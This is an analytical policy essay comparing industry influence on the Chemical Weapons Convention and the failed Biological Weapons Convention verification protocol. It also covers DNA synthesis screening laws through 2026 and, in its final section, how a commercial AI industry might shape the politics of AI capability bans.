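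She also thought the Americans were insincere in complaining that the text was too weak. The United States had itself pressed for the ban on sampling during visits, for the host's control over access and for fewer declared sites. Pearson and colleagues also criticised the United States, counting about 16 American working papers among the more than 450 that governments had submitted, compared with 44 from Britain and 78 from South Africa. The number of papers is a poor measure of influence, since the United States still changed the text a great deal. But it does suggest that the American delegation put more effort into limiting other countries' proposals than into offering its own.

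PhRMA got only part of what it wanted. It opposed all non-challenge visits, but the chairman's text allowed up to 90 random visits a year. The text also required a simple majority vote instead of the three-quarters vote PhRMA had sought. PhRMA did get managed access, no compulsory sampling and, for many of its members, several years without random visits. The government proposed compulsory clarification visits in 1998 without consulting the industry, which suggests that the industry did not control policy. But the exemption for large drug makers is hard to explain unless the industry had some influence.

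Winzoski reached a similar conclusion. She argued that the industry's concern for trade secrets, and especially its demand for managed access, helped weaken the planned inspections, which added to officials' doubts that the inspections would work. But she placed most of the blame on the government. Any industry will try to minimise regulation, she wrote, and it is the government's job to decide what the national interest requires.

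The evidence supports her account of the industry's influence. Her division of the blame is a moral judgement, and a reader could reasonably hold companies more responsible than she does for the effects of their lobbying on a weapons ban. But PhRMA's endorsement probably could not have saved the Protocol in July 2001. The objections about biodefence and export controls would have remained, and so would the belief that inspections could not verify the treaty. Lacey (2001), a senior State Department official, told Congress two weeks before the rejection that the BWC was "inherently difficult to verify" and that detecting cheating required national intelligence. An endorsement would have mattered more later, if a president had signed the Protocol and needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve it.

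### Trial inspections

Governments and companies could have settled part of this argument with trials in which a team visited a real plant under the draft rules and the company then checked what the visitors had learned. Countries other than the United States, most of them American allies, reported 12 such trials during the negotiations. According to Rosenberg, they concluded from every trial that non-challenge visits would increase confidence in compliance and that companies could protect their secrets. Many American allies favoured visits, so these results may be somewhat optimistic. Rosenberg wrote that any new trials would have to be multinational, with a special effort to show that they were unbiased.

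The United States submitted no official reports of trials to the Ad Hoc Group, although the Defense Department held a trial visit at an American vaccine plant in October 1995. In 1999 a US law called for a series of trial visits and investigations at industrial sites. When Koch testified the following September, her department was still preparing its first exercise under the law, at one of its own facilities. After the rejection, the *Bulletin*'s editorial proposed that governments run joint trials at both biodefence and industrial sites, starting from the chairman's text.

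In 2004 industry experts drew up a plan for trial inspections for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington. They knew how biological plants work, so they were well placed to design a fair test of the industry's objections. But the Protocol negotiations had stopped three years earlier, so there was no draft agreement for the results to improve. The plan did not lead to an inspection system, and the BWC still has none. Compliance and verification returned to the agenda in 2022, when members set up the working group whose meetings CBW Events follows.

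## Company screening and biological weapons rules since 2001

The BWC still has no inspectors, so the most regular checks against misuse of biotechnology are those that companies make on their customers. These checks are most developed in DNA synthesis, the business of making DNA to order. A researcher sends a company a genetic sequence as a string of letters, and the company builds the molecule and ships it. Most buyers are drug companies, universities and contract research firms. Some laboratories can make DNA themselves with a benchtop synthesiser.

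Researchers use synthetic DNA to develop vaccines, gene therapies and crops, but a company that sells it could unknowingly supply the genes of a dangerous virus. In 2002 scientists at Stony Brook, New York, reported making poliovirus from synthetic genetic material, without any live virus. The result changed the policy debate, though it did not surprise biologists, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026).

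### How a check works

The company checks both the order and the customer. Software compares the sequence, and the protein it would produce, with databases of known genes, including those of regulated pathogens and toxins. If the software finds a worrying match, an expert decides whether to accept the order, refuse it or ask the customer for more information.

Customers give the company their name, institution and address, which it checks against government lists of prohibited buyers. A customer who wants genes from a regulated pathogen must also explain the intended use, and the company independently verifies the customer. Members of the main industry association keep their screening records for eight years. American companies can report suspicious orders to the FBI.

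Vaccine developers need some of the same genes as a weapons maker would, so a match does not mean that the customer has done anything wrong. The company uses the databases to identify orders to review, then questions the customer to try to establish the purpose. Similarly, the CWC's schedules list chemicals to monitor, while its general purpose criterion bases the prohibition on intended use.

Screening can also expose trade secrets, since an order can reveal what a customer is developing. An early program called Blackwatch avoided sending orders to an outside database. SecureDNA, a free system that began at MIT in 2019, compares orders with its list of dangerous sequences while both are encrypted. This protects the customer's design and keeps people with bad intentions from using the list as a guide.

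### Why companies wanted a standard

Blue Heron Biotech, founded in 1999, was one of the first companies to screen orders, and it agreed to test Blackwatch after the anthrax letters of 2001. In December 2004 Congress made the unauthorised synthesis of smallpox virus a crime, with a minimum sentence of 25 years. The law defined the virus so broadly that it arguably covered the related virus used in smallpox vaccine. DNA makers feared they could help commit a serious felony by filling an ordinary order.

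In June 2006 a Guardian reporter bought a small piece of smallpox DNA, chosen with scientists' help to minimize the hazard. That summer Blue Heron and six other companies formed a consortium to prevent misuse and to lobby for sensible regulation before something went wrong. The CMA had given a similar reason for joining the chemical weapons talks. The consortium agreed with the FBI on how to report suspicious orders, but it depended on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

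The International Association Synthetic Biology, founded by five German companies in 2007, finalised the first industry standard, a code of conduct, on 3 November 2009. The code required a human expert to examine the closest match for each order, which was expensive. A few months earlier, two of the largest DNA makers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, had proposed a faster and cheaper check that used a preselected list and no experts. Critics objected that many companies were already doing better, and the two firms had dropped the idea by September.

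On 19 November 2009 GeneArt, DNA2.0 and three other companies announced the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), which is now the main industry association. Its protocol was very similar to the German code and included expert review. Competition had nearly produced a weaker standard, which no law would have prevented.

The US government was slower and less demanding. In 2006 its biosecurity advisers recommended making common screening standards mandatory and limiting federal funding to researchers who bought from companies that met them. Officials chose voluntary guidance, which was easy to update and needed no new regulator. When the government published the final guidance in October 2010, some companies said it set a lower standard than the industry already followed.

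### Who screens and who pays

The IGSC represents most of the world's gene synthesis capacity, according to AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026), though this does not mean that most companies screen. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that by 2024 the major suppliers commonly screened, but smaller ones did so inconsistently.

Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, wants more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, also want to keep it unclear which suppliers are lax, so that criminals cannot seek them out. This is sensible, but it makes it harder for the public to judge how well voluntary screening works.

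Screening has become a larger share of the cost of DNA because the price of synthesis has dropped steadily, while companies still need expensive experts to examine matches. Suppose an average order costs $5 to check. If the price of the order falls from $500 to $100, the check rises from 1 percent of the price to 5 percent. A competitor that does not screen can keep that money or offer a lower price.

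Companies that screen get some protection against liability. They also help prevent a disaster that would damage the whole industry's sales, but competitors that do not screen share this benefit without paying for screening. Companies that screen therefore have a commercial reason to want a law that requires every company to do so.

### What companies said about actual bills

In January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741), the first bipartisan US bill to require private suppliers to screen orders, whoever their customers are. It would direct the Commerce Department to make companies screen both orders and customers. The department would also compile the list of dangerous sequences, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers introduce bill to screen sales of potentially dangerous synthetic DNA* (2026).

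The DNA makers Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies endorsed the bill, as did the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, according to the Office of Senator Tom Cotton's *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework* (2026). Aclid, which sells screening software and would probably gain customers under the bill, also supported it. In June, researchers, security experts and former White House officials published an open letter calling for mandatory screening, as reported in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). The industry signatories of *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* included the chief executives of Twist and Ansa, another DNA maker, and the chair of the IGSC.

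Large companies may also support a mandate because they can comply more easily than small ones. Mehta and Hopkins warn that regulation could entrench large companies, and Steve Forbes made a similar argument about the CWC in 1997. Free software reduces this risk, and small suppliers can outsource screening, but they would still have to pay for that or for their own experts.

State bills have met more resistance from industry. In 2021 a Maryland bill would have required DNA suppliers to obtain certification, with fines of up to $1,000 a day for operating without it. The Maryland Tech Council opposed it, partly because it wanted one federal rule rather than "a patchwork of state laws". The bill was withdrawn before a floor vote.

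California's AB 1864, introduced in February 2026, faced a similar objection. Biocom California, which represents drug and biotechnology companies as well as research institutions, opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. The California Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *AB 1864* (2026) records its reasons. Biocom did not want the state health department to regulate DNA synthesis, because it thought the department lacked the expertise. It also objected to several technical requirements, including screening for sequences as short as 50 nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code), down from an earlier minimum of 200. It expected higher costs and slower research, with uncertain benefits for security.

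The final law met some of these objections. Legislators removed the health department's power to write rules, delayed the stricter technical requirements until October 2027 and stated that the law does not regulate companies that only buy DNA. But they kept the technical requirements and raised the maximum fine from $1,000 to $5,000 a day. The changes closely match Biocom's complaints, which suggests that Biocom had some influence, though legislators may have had other reasons. By the time the bill reached the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the committee had received no timely opposition, according to its *AB 1864* (2026). The AI company Anthropic supported the bill, but the committee's list of supporters included no DNA maker.

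The companies that endorsed the federal bill sell DNA or screening, while many of Biocom's members buy DNA. Sellers that already screen gain if their competitors have to do the same, but buyers may pay more and wait longer, and they get little commercial benefit.

### The law in late 2026

| Place | Rule | Who has to screen | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | National policy of 5 November 2026 | Suppliers to researchers with federal life-science funding | Full effect in October 2027 |
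| United States | S. 3741 | All companies selling in the country | Congress has not passed it |
| California | AB 1864 | All companies that make or sell synthetic DNA in the state | Signed on 30 September 2026 |
| European Union | Biotech Act | All companies that make or sell synthetic DNA in the EU | Proposal, with adoption expected in 2027 |
| United Kingdom | Guidance of October 2024 | Nobody, because it is voluntary | Published |

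American law restricts who may have certain dangerous sequences and where companies may export them. A supplier can therefore break the law by sending one to the wrong customer, even though no federal law requires it to screen orders.

The Biden administration told federally funded researchers that, starting in April 2025, they should buy only from companies that screened. President Trump withdrew that rule in May 2025 and ordered a replacement within 90 days. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* reports that the White House issued the replacement, which is the new federal policy, 15 months late. In the meantime, some researchers did not know which guidelines applied to them.

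Under the old rule, suppliers only had to declare that they complied. The new policy requires them to use screening systems that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, as CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains. Benchtop machines will have to refuse any job that a verified system has not authorised. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and the violation can also count against the researcher's institution.

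Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would get enough money for the work, according to a Chinese news report by 王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. The policy makes NIST's duties subject to available funding, and a later president can change it.

The main gap in the policy is privately funded research. About a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding, according to an estimate in *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. Suppliers with both federally and privately funded customers may decide to screen them all, but the policy does not require it. A supplier with only privately funded customers has little reason to pay for screening. NTI wants Congress to close the gap by combining S. 3741 with a House bill, H.R. 10197, which was introduced on 31 August 2026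 and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee (PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197* (2026)). If neither bill passes before the new Congress meets in January 2027, both will have to be reintroduced.

California's law, *AB 1864* (2026, text on GovBuddy), has no such gap, but it ties companies to the federal framework of September 2024 and turns every "should" in it into a requirement. Later federal versions do not apply unless the legislature adopts them. The federal government replaced the framework five weeks after the governor signed the bill, so companies that sell to federally funded researchers in California will have to satisfy both sets of rules. The Maryland Tech Council had warned about this kind of patchwork.

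The European proposal is stricter than the American federal policy. National authorities would audit suppliers, and a company that broke the rules could be fined up to 5 percent of its worldwide annual revenue. Under the British guidance, suppliers should check every customer's identity and keep records of sensitive orders for at least three years, but the guidance has no comparable means of enforcement. The advocacy group ARI (2026) noted in January that the British government had said it would consider making screening mandatory.

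China has no national screening policy, although large Chinese suppliers such as BGI belong to the IGSC. Foreign companies have a reason to screen because the United States buys about 30 to 40 percent of the world's synthetic DNA. Mehta and Hopkins think a law covering all American sales could affect roughly half of global orders.

### The BWC working group

In December 2022, BWC members agreed to set up a working group on strengthening the convention. Its subjects include compliance and verification, national laws, scientific developments and international cooperation. Members allowed it to consider legally binding measures, which had been off the agenda since the Protocol failed in 2001. They hoped it would finish by the end of 2025.

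The proposals that advanced furthest were for two new bodies, one to review developments in science and technology and the other to organise cooperation and assistance. Neither body would carry out inspections. Verification was harder to agree on because Russia and many non-aligned countries have long wanted to negotiate a binding agreement, while the United States has doubted since 2001 that inspections could verify the treaty. Governments also disagreed about whether to set up the new bodies quickly or settle everything as one package. Like the Protocol negotiators, the group decides by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement.

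In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the BWC with an AI verification system. Such a system would still need information about laboratories, equipment and purchases. Companies hold much of it, so governments would again have to decide what companies must disclose and who may see it.

In August 2026 the group had only five days of talks left. Even if it agrees on a report, the 2027 review conference would have to adopt any recommendations, and a binding agreement would need further negotiation and ratification.

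Companies have no vote in the group, and the disputes that have delayed it are mainly between governments. DNA makers' most visible work has instead been on industry protocols, national bills and technical standards. In 2024 the International Organization for Standardization published the first globally negotiated standard for screening DNA orders. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* points out that countries do not have to adopt it.

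### Whether screening helps or replaces a treaty

Screening makes it harder for a private buyer to obtain dangerous DNA, but it does much less to stop a government with its own laboratories. The Soviet Union built its biological weapons programme before there was a commercial DNA industry. Treaty inspections mostly guard against governments, and some way to check on states would still be needed even if every supplier screened its orders.

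A screening law is one way for a BWC member to meet its duty to prevent biological weapons work at home. Screening will also get companies used to outsiders checking their work, because NIST plans to test suppliers and their screening systems. If these tests don't expose customers' secrets, the industry will find it harder to argue that any outside check is too risky. But testing a supplier's software is much less intrusive than letting foreign inspectors into a drug plant.

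The Protocol failed eight years before the first industry standard, so voluntary screening did not cause the lack of treaty inspections. Screening could still make governments less interested in a new agreement, though neither Mehta and Hopkins nor Epstein and colleagues describe a government using it as a reason to reject inspections. Mehta and Hopkins recommend using access to the American market to spread screening abroad "without a single multilateral treaty". That may well be the fastest way to reach foreign suppliers, but it would not verify what governments do.

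There is better evidence that voluntary screening delayed national laws. In 2015, researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics research centre, found that voluntary compliance was already widespread in the United States, which made a law seem less urgent. The federal government did not begin to require verified screening until 2026, twenty years after its advisers had recommended a mandatory standard. Yet the voluntary system later made regulation easier. It gave officials a tested procedure to copy and created a group of companies that had already paid for screening and wanted their competitors to pay too.

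## Why the two industries acted differently

In 1997 PhRMA and the Biotechnology Industry Organization asked the Senate to approve the CWC, although it also covers drug and biotechnology plants. Around the same time, PhRMA opposed every visit under the BWC Protocol that did not follow an accusation. The type of industry alone cannot explain the difference, because PhRMA took both positions on behalf of the same hundred or so companies.

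The contrast is sharpest over inspections of suspected sites. PhRMA endorsed the CWC, under which a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's council votes to stop it, but wanted the Protocol to require a three-quarters vote in favour of an inspection. Companies may not have expected to face challenge inspections under the CWC. The White House leaflet *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective* predicted that these inspections were more likely at military sites than at commercial ones.

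The CWC's routine rules also required little of most drug companies. Some people in the industry complained in the late 1990s that the Protocol would be a new type of burden, and Perry Robinson replied that the CWC already covered them. That was true in law, but a drug company might not have to declare its plants under the CWC, because of the exemption for firms that only mix ingredients, the usual 200-tonne threshold for unlisted chemicals or the unsettled status of fermentation. The Protocol would have started with the fermenters and vaccine plants that the CWC mostly leaves alone.

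The Senate gave the industry a further assurance by attaching a condition to the CWC called "Protection of Advanced Biotechnology". Clinton certified in *Letter to Congressional Leaders Reporting a Certification Required by the Ratification Resolution* (1997) that the treaty's limits were not significantly harming the legitimate business of American chemical, biotechnology and drug firms. The letter is weak evidence about inspections because American companies did not have to file declarations until 2000.

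PhRMA was also responding to texts at different stages. The CWC was finished, so PhRMA could only support it, oppose it or stay silent. The Protocol was still a draft, so PhRMA could gain by objecting while negotiators could still change the rules. The CMA had likewise pressed for changes to the CWC before 1992. Some of PhRMA's opposition may therefore have been bargaining, and PhRMA never had to take a position on a finished Protocol.

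### Six possible explanations

Winzoski argues that chemical companies wanted to repair their public image. This helps explain why the CMA put so much work into the CWC, and it fits the broad contrast between the industries, because drug companies had no scandal like Agent Orange or Bhopal. But it does not explain why PhRMA endorsed the CWC and opposed visits under the Protocol, since its reputation was the same both times. A good reputation may even make a company more cautious, because it has more to lose from a false accusation.

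The two treaties put different secrets at risk. In a July 1998 position paper, PhRMA listed "the potential loss of proprietary information" first among the risks of inspections, before damage to reputations and the cost of regulation. BWPP's *Civil society preparations for the 7th BWC Review Conference 2011* quotes the paper. In its 1999 law on trial visits, Congress recognised that "one bacterium strain can represent a large proportion of a company's investment", according to the joint paper by Woollett and others from PhRMA and FAS.

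An inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention threatens trade secrets less than a biological weapons inspection would, because the host can limit the analysis of a sample to listed chemicals and so keep a drug's recipe secret. Trade secrets also divided the chemical industry, since specialty firms such as Dixie Chemical had more to lose from disclosure than makers of bulk chemicals.

Yet the July 1998 draft of the Protocol let companies refuse sampling, and the industry still opposed the visits two years later. Companies may have distrusted a rule that governments could still change, or had other objections that mattered as much.

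Measuring quantities is also more useful for controlling chemical weapons than biological ones. The CWC exempts most small users by weight, and its inspectors can compare what goes into a plant with what comes out. Neither method works well with living organisms. Harris (2019) explains in *Dual-Use Threats* that a small seed stock can later produce a large amount of a biological agent, so monitoring stored quantities achieves little. With enough nutrients and space, one milligram of a culture that doubled in weight every hour would grow into almost 17 kilograms in a day. Even records accurate to the gram might therefore not show that a company had made no weapon.

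The Protocol's drafters therefore turned to the size of equipment. In early 1998 they were choosing between 100 and 1,000 litres of total fermenter capacity as the threshold for requiring declarations from certain plants. Even the lower threshold would have missed the 50-litre fermenter that Tucker thought sufficient for an arsenal. A threshold low enough to catch it would have covered a huge number of harmless laboratories.

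The problem is specific to organisms. Toxins do not multiply, and the CWC controls two of them, ricin and saxitoxin, by weight. Even for chemicals, Perry Robinson doubted that a simple weight threshold was the best way to find the plants most open to abuse. He called it a compromise that senior industry representatives had helped to negotiate. Thresholds may have done as much to make the CWC acceptable to companies as to make it effective.

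The difficulty with quantities made biological visits less useful, though it did not by itself make them more burdensome for companies. Companies were weighing the burden against the benefit, so PhRMA could argue that its members would be risking valuable microbes for a visit that was unlikely to catch anyone.

Trade penalties gave American chemical exporters a reason to want the CWC ratified by April 1997. The Protocol never took effect, so no drug company lost sales because its country had not joined. The penalties explain the urgency of the chemical industry's support at the end, but they cannot explain why the CMA had backed a ban since 1978 or why it joined the negotiators' work in 1987.

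Trial inspections also went better for the chemical industry. Governments and the CMA rehearsed CWC inspections in civilian plants, while American drug companies had few trials and the badly coordinated Pfizer visit. The chemical trials probably improved the rules and kept the industry's support without creating it. The CMA had supported a ban for years before the trials, and an industry that already wants a treaty is more likely to offer its plants for them.

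The Pfizer visit is better evidence that a bad experience can do harm, because it came two years before PhRMA set out its objections. But the harm was not permanent or universal. Experts from the drug and biotechnology industry volunteered to design the trial inspections that CSIS (2004) published, and the institute held up the chemical industry's work on the CWC as their model.

Governments had their own secrets to protect under both treaties, but Washington wanted inspections more for the CWC than for the Protocol. It had demanded CWC inspections throughout the 1980s, and American law already required the Army to destroy its chemical stockpile whether or not the Senate approved the treaty. The biodefence programme, however, was growing during the Protocol talks, and for three years American agencies could not agree on what kind of visits to support.

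The CMA was therefore helping a government that wanted a treaty, while PhRMA was dealing with a divided one. This difference explains what happened to the two agreements better than it explains what the companies wanted. But an association also has less reason to make concessions when its government may never sign.

| Explanation | Chemical industry and the CWC | Drug and biotechnology industry and the Protocol | How well it explains the difference |
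|---|---|---|---|
| Public disgrace | Agent Orange, Love Canal and Bhopal | No comparable scandal | Partly, but PhRMA's reputation was the same in both cases |
| Core secrets | Mostly process details, which a plant can often cover | Microbes that a thief could grow | Well, though opposition continued after companies could refuse sampling |
| Quantities | Weight thresholds and comparison of inputs with outputs | A tiny stock can become a large one | Well for the value of inspections, less well for companies' motives |
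| Trade penalties | Threatened American exporters from 1997 | Never applied | Only for the final push to ratify |
| Trial inspections | Early, and with the industry's help | A badly run visit and few American trials | Partly, but willing industries may hold more trials |
| Governments' secrets | A problem, but Washington wanted inspections | A problem, and Washington was divided | Better for the treaties' fate than for companies' views |

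The two industries acted differently mainly because an inspection put more trade secrets at risk at a biological plant than at a chemical plant, and could prove less about whether the plant was making weapons. Proof was harder at a biological plant because a weapon requires much less biological agent than chemical agent.

### Vaynman and Volpe's theory

In *Dual Use Deception*, the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe (2023) try to explain such differences by the technology itself. Under every arms control agreement, governments need enough information to catch cheats, but the inspections that supply it can also expose secrets unrelated to the treaty. Vaynman and Volpe argue that the severity of this dilemma depends on two features of the technology.

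The first feature is distinguishability, meaning how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by how a technology looks, how people develop and deploy it, and how fast they could convert it to weapons. A battleship looks different from a cargo ship, but sarin and ethylene glycol, a common industrial chemical, are both clear, colourless and odourless liquids. Inspectors need to get closer when the uses are harder to tell apart.

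The other feature is integration, meaning how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. The more widely they use it, the more inspectors checking for one weapon may learn about other weapons or valuable products.

| Military and civilian uses | Range of uses | What the theory predicts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Narrow | The fewest obstacles to agreement | Long-range missiles since 1970 |
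| Easy to tell apart | Wide | Agreements that rely on national intelligence or restrict inspectors | Warships |
| Hard to tell apart | Narrow | Intrusive inspections of a narrow range of activities | Nuclear technology |
| Hard to tell apart | Wide | A "dead zone" where agreement is nearly impossible | Anti-satellite weapons since 1970 |

Vaynman and Volpe applied this scheme to 24 weapon technologies, some in more than one period. They found five cases in the dead zone, including drones, cyber weapons and biotechnology since 1953. Those five cases produced only one agreement, the BWC.

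The theory has difficulty here because it rates chemicals and modern biotechnology the same on both features. In each case, military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and armed forces use the weapons narrowly while the civilian economy uses the technology widely. The two features alone therefore predict the same outcome for both treaties.

Vaynman and Volpe distinguish the cases by whether military or commercial worries mattered more in the negotiations. If military worries dominate, the weapons' narrow military use should make intrusive inspections tolerable, as in the CWC. If commercial worries dominate, the technology's wide civilian use should put an agreement in the dead zone, as with the Protocol. They argue that commercial worries were milder for chemicals because the technology was mature and widespread by the 1990s, and few of its remaining secrets would have given a competitor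 much advantage. National authorities also regulated chemical plants heavily already. Biotechnology companies were still making discoveries they wanted to keep secret.

The point about maturity is persuasive and fits what companies said about their secrets. But maturity then explains the difference, rather than either of the theory's two main features. The point about regulation is weaker, because drug makers were also used to inspections, including demanding ones by foreign regulators.

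Parts of their history also fit the record poorly. They write that governments convinced the chemical industry to accept intrusive monitoring, but the CMA had long backed a ban, and the industry associations later asked for wider inspections. They also find that the military saw few risks in CWC inspections, but the Office of Technology Assessment considered military and intelligence secrets a much greater problem in the talks than trade secrets. Biodefence laboratories were a similar problem for the Protocol. They rate the military use of both technologies as narrow, which understates how much these secrets mattered.

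The theory predicts almost no agreements in the dead zone, yet governments agreed on the BWC. Vaynman and Volpe still count the treaty as moderate support because it has no inspections, the Soviet Union cheated and later talks failed. Those facts do show that the treaty is weak, but counting them as support makes the prediction hard to disprove. Only a biological treaty with working inspections would have clearly contradicted it.

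They do not claim that technology decides everything. Daley (2026) uses their theory just as modestly in *Proving the Negative*, writing that disputes over commercial confidentiality, biodefence and export controls helped to defeat the Protocol, and that the nature of biotechnology made those disputes harder to settle. On that reading, the theory helps explain why biological inspections are difficult, but it is a poor guide to whether governments will agree on a ban.

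### Whether bans are easier before industries invest

The BWC seems to support a common argument that governments should ban a weapon before companies have invested in the technology behind it. Governments agreed on the treaty in 1972, a year before scientists developed the techniques for modifying the genes of living organisms. American regulators approved the first genetically engineered drug in 1982 and had approved more than 125 by 2000. When governments tried to add inspections to the treaty in the 1990s, the industry had far more to protect than it had in 1972.

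But countries agreed on the BWC in 1972, before the biotechnology industry existed, and acting that early still did not produce a treaty with inspections, mainly because the Soviet Union would not accept inspectors on its territory. *The Shortcomings of Indeterminacy in Arms Control Regimes* (2017) likewise attributes the treaty's flaws to compromises that the great powers made for their own security during the Cold War.

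Some commercial interests in biology already existed when the BWC was drafted. Drug companies had mass-produced penicillin since the 1940s, and Vaynman and Volpe write that the drafters already saw how intrusive inspections would have to be as biology spread through science and business. They date biotechnology's wide civilian use from 1953, when scientists discovered the structure of DNA, although in their account its uses multiplied only after 1973. If they had chosen the later date, they would have placed the BWC outside the dead zone, alongside nuclear technology in the group where they expect agreements with intrusive inspections. Their theory would then fit the ban's existence but not its lack of inspections.

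Another reason the ban was easy had little to do with companies. The United States had already decided to give up its biological weapons, which it thought had little military value. American officials assumed the Soviet Union would see little to gain from cheating. They were wrong, and the Soviet programme grew. A government that believes a weapon is nearly useless can give it up at any stage of an industry's growth, but it may care too little about checking that others do the same.

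The CWC is the clearest counterexample to the timing argument. Governments agreed to the treaty and its inspections even though the chemical industry was already vast and the United States still held a large stockpile.

The CWC took longer to negotiate than the BWC. Governments worked out the BWC between 1968 and 1971, whereas talks on a complete chemical ban began in 1980 and ended in 1992. Most of that difference probably comes from inspections. Even after the Soviet Union accepted them in 1987, negotiators needed five more years to finish the CWC. Negotiators of the BWC Protocol spent more than six years on biological inspections and failed to reach agreement.

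Agreeing on a ban and agreeing to inspections are therefore separate problems, and commercial investment affects them differently. A ban threatens those who want the weapon or earn money from it. By the late 1980s few large chemical companies did either, and the general purpose criterion kept their civilian products legal, so a large civilian business gave them no reason to oppose the ban. Inspections also affect companies that have never made a weapon, because they could expose trade secrets, and the risk is greater for companies whose secrets are more valuable.

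Delay may not always make inspections harder. If Vaynman and Volpe are right about maturity, companies may resist most while a technology is young and firms are guarding new discoveries, then less once competitors know most of the same methods. The best time to negotiate inspections would then be either before a commercial industry exists or long after it has matured. Biotechnology does not seem to have reached the later stage. NTI's *Enhancing Transparency for Bioscience R&D* (2025), which urges companies and governments to make research more open, describes life science as advancing at breakneck speed.

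Two cases cannot establish such a pattern. The chemical and biological talks differed in all six ways listed in the table, and also in their dates and the governments in power, so many combinations of causes could explain both outcomes. The cases are also not independent, because the Protocol's drafters borrowed from the CWC and the same American agencies worked on both. Comparing PhRMA's contrasting positions helps because it holds the association constant, but the rules, the risks and the stage of negotiation its members faced all differed.

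Comparing companies within one industry would separate the causes better. If companies objected mainly to protect their secrets, makers of old vaccines and unpatented antibiotics should have objected less than firms with newly engineered microbes. If they objected mainly because they distrusted Washington, American companies of both kinds should have objected more than their European competitors. Rosenberg reported that European drug companies worked with governments that supported the Protocol, which suggests that national politics mattered, although EuropaBio, the European biotechnology association, also condemned routine inspections.

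## How a large commercial AI sector would change the politics of bans

Some proposals to control AI restrict how people may use it. A capability prohibition goes further and forbids anyone to build or possess AI with a given ability, whatever its intended use. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, called for one in its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at almost every mental task, until scientists broadly agree that it can be developed safely and the public strongly supports doing so.

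### Whether it is too early for a ban

Critics say legislators cannot sensibly ban something nobody has built. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in October 2023 that the debate about existential risk was premature until someone had designed a system that could learn as well as a cat. On this view, a government that acts early will probably misjudge which technology is dangerous, and may give up real benefits to prevent a harm that would not have happened.

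The argument has since lost force for many abilities. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that AI is surpassing human capabilities "in domain after domain". Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and still opposes stopping or pausing development because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, people would lose its benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely.

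Supporters of early action worry that a technology will become harder to control while governments wait. David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, it is easy to control, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people depend on the technology that controlling it is slow and expensive. Karpf (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, arguing that any new technology develops in whatever direction is profitable unless regulation changes what is profitable. In *The World Has Arms Control Regimes, But AI Companies Are Not Answering*, Sofi (2026) urges governments to act before companies have built the whole oversight system internally.

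The large civilian chemical and biotechnology industries were a bigger obstacle to inspections than to the bans on chemical and biological weapons. Governments can no longer regulate AI before it has an industry, but they could still ban a particular capability before anyone earns money from it.

Even that may be too late to avoid opposition, because investors pay for abilities before they exist. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. In the same document, the company warned investors that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Karpf notes that the company also claimed its potential market was $30 trillion. Investors who believe such figures are paying mostly for what future models will do, so a ban on a future ability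 could reduce a company's value today.

### One model with many uses

In the 1980s a chemical company could refuse to supply the Army's binary weapons programme and go on selling everything else it made.

An AI company often has no separate product to give up under a ban. It sells access to a general model, and the same weights (the numbers adjusted in training) that help a student with organic chemistry may also help someone make a poison. The company can remove some subjects from the training data or train the model to refuse certain requests, but both methods can make the model less useful to honest customers. A ban's cost to the company therefore depends on how much of the model's ordinary work uses the banned ability.

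### Three possible bans

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. A ban on letting AI launch these weapons would cost AI companies almost nothing. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, so an AI launch system would have at most nine customers, and companies could still sell those governments software for other work. Companies also wouldn't have to change their general-purpose models. They could support this ban as easily as the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA) supported a ban on chemical weapons, which its members no longer made.

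AI companies' support would do little to help verify the ban, because the evidence of compliance is inside military command systems that governments keep secret. A few defence contractors might also object if the ban covered software they sell for detecting missile attacks or advising commanders.

A ban on helping people make chemical or biological weapons affects more companies. The big AI developers earn little from such help and have good reason to fear a disaster that investigators trace to their model. Sofi reports that Anthropic advertised for a specialist in chemical weapons and explosives to design tests of what Claude can do, and that OpenAI reportedly advertised a nearly identical job. These companies already accept the aim of such a ban, so they would be more likely to argue about how a regulator measures dangerous help and who is liable when a user gets around the safeguards.

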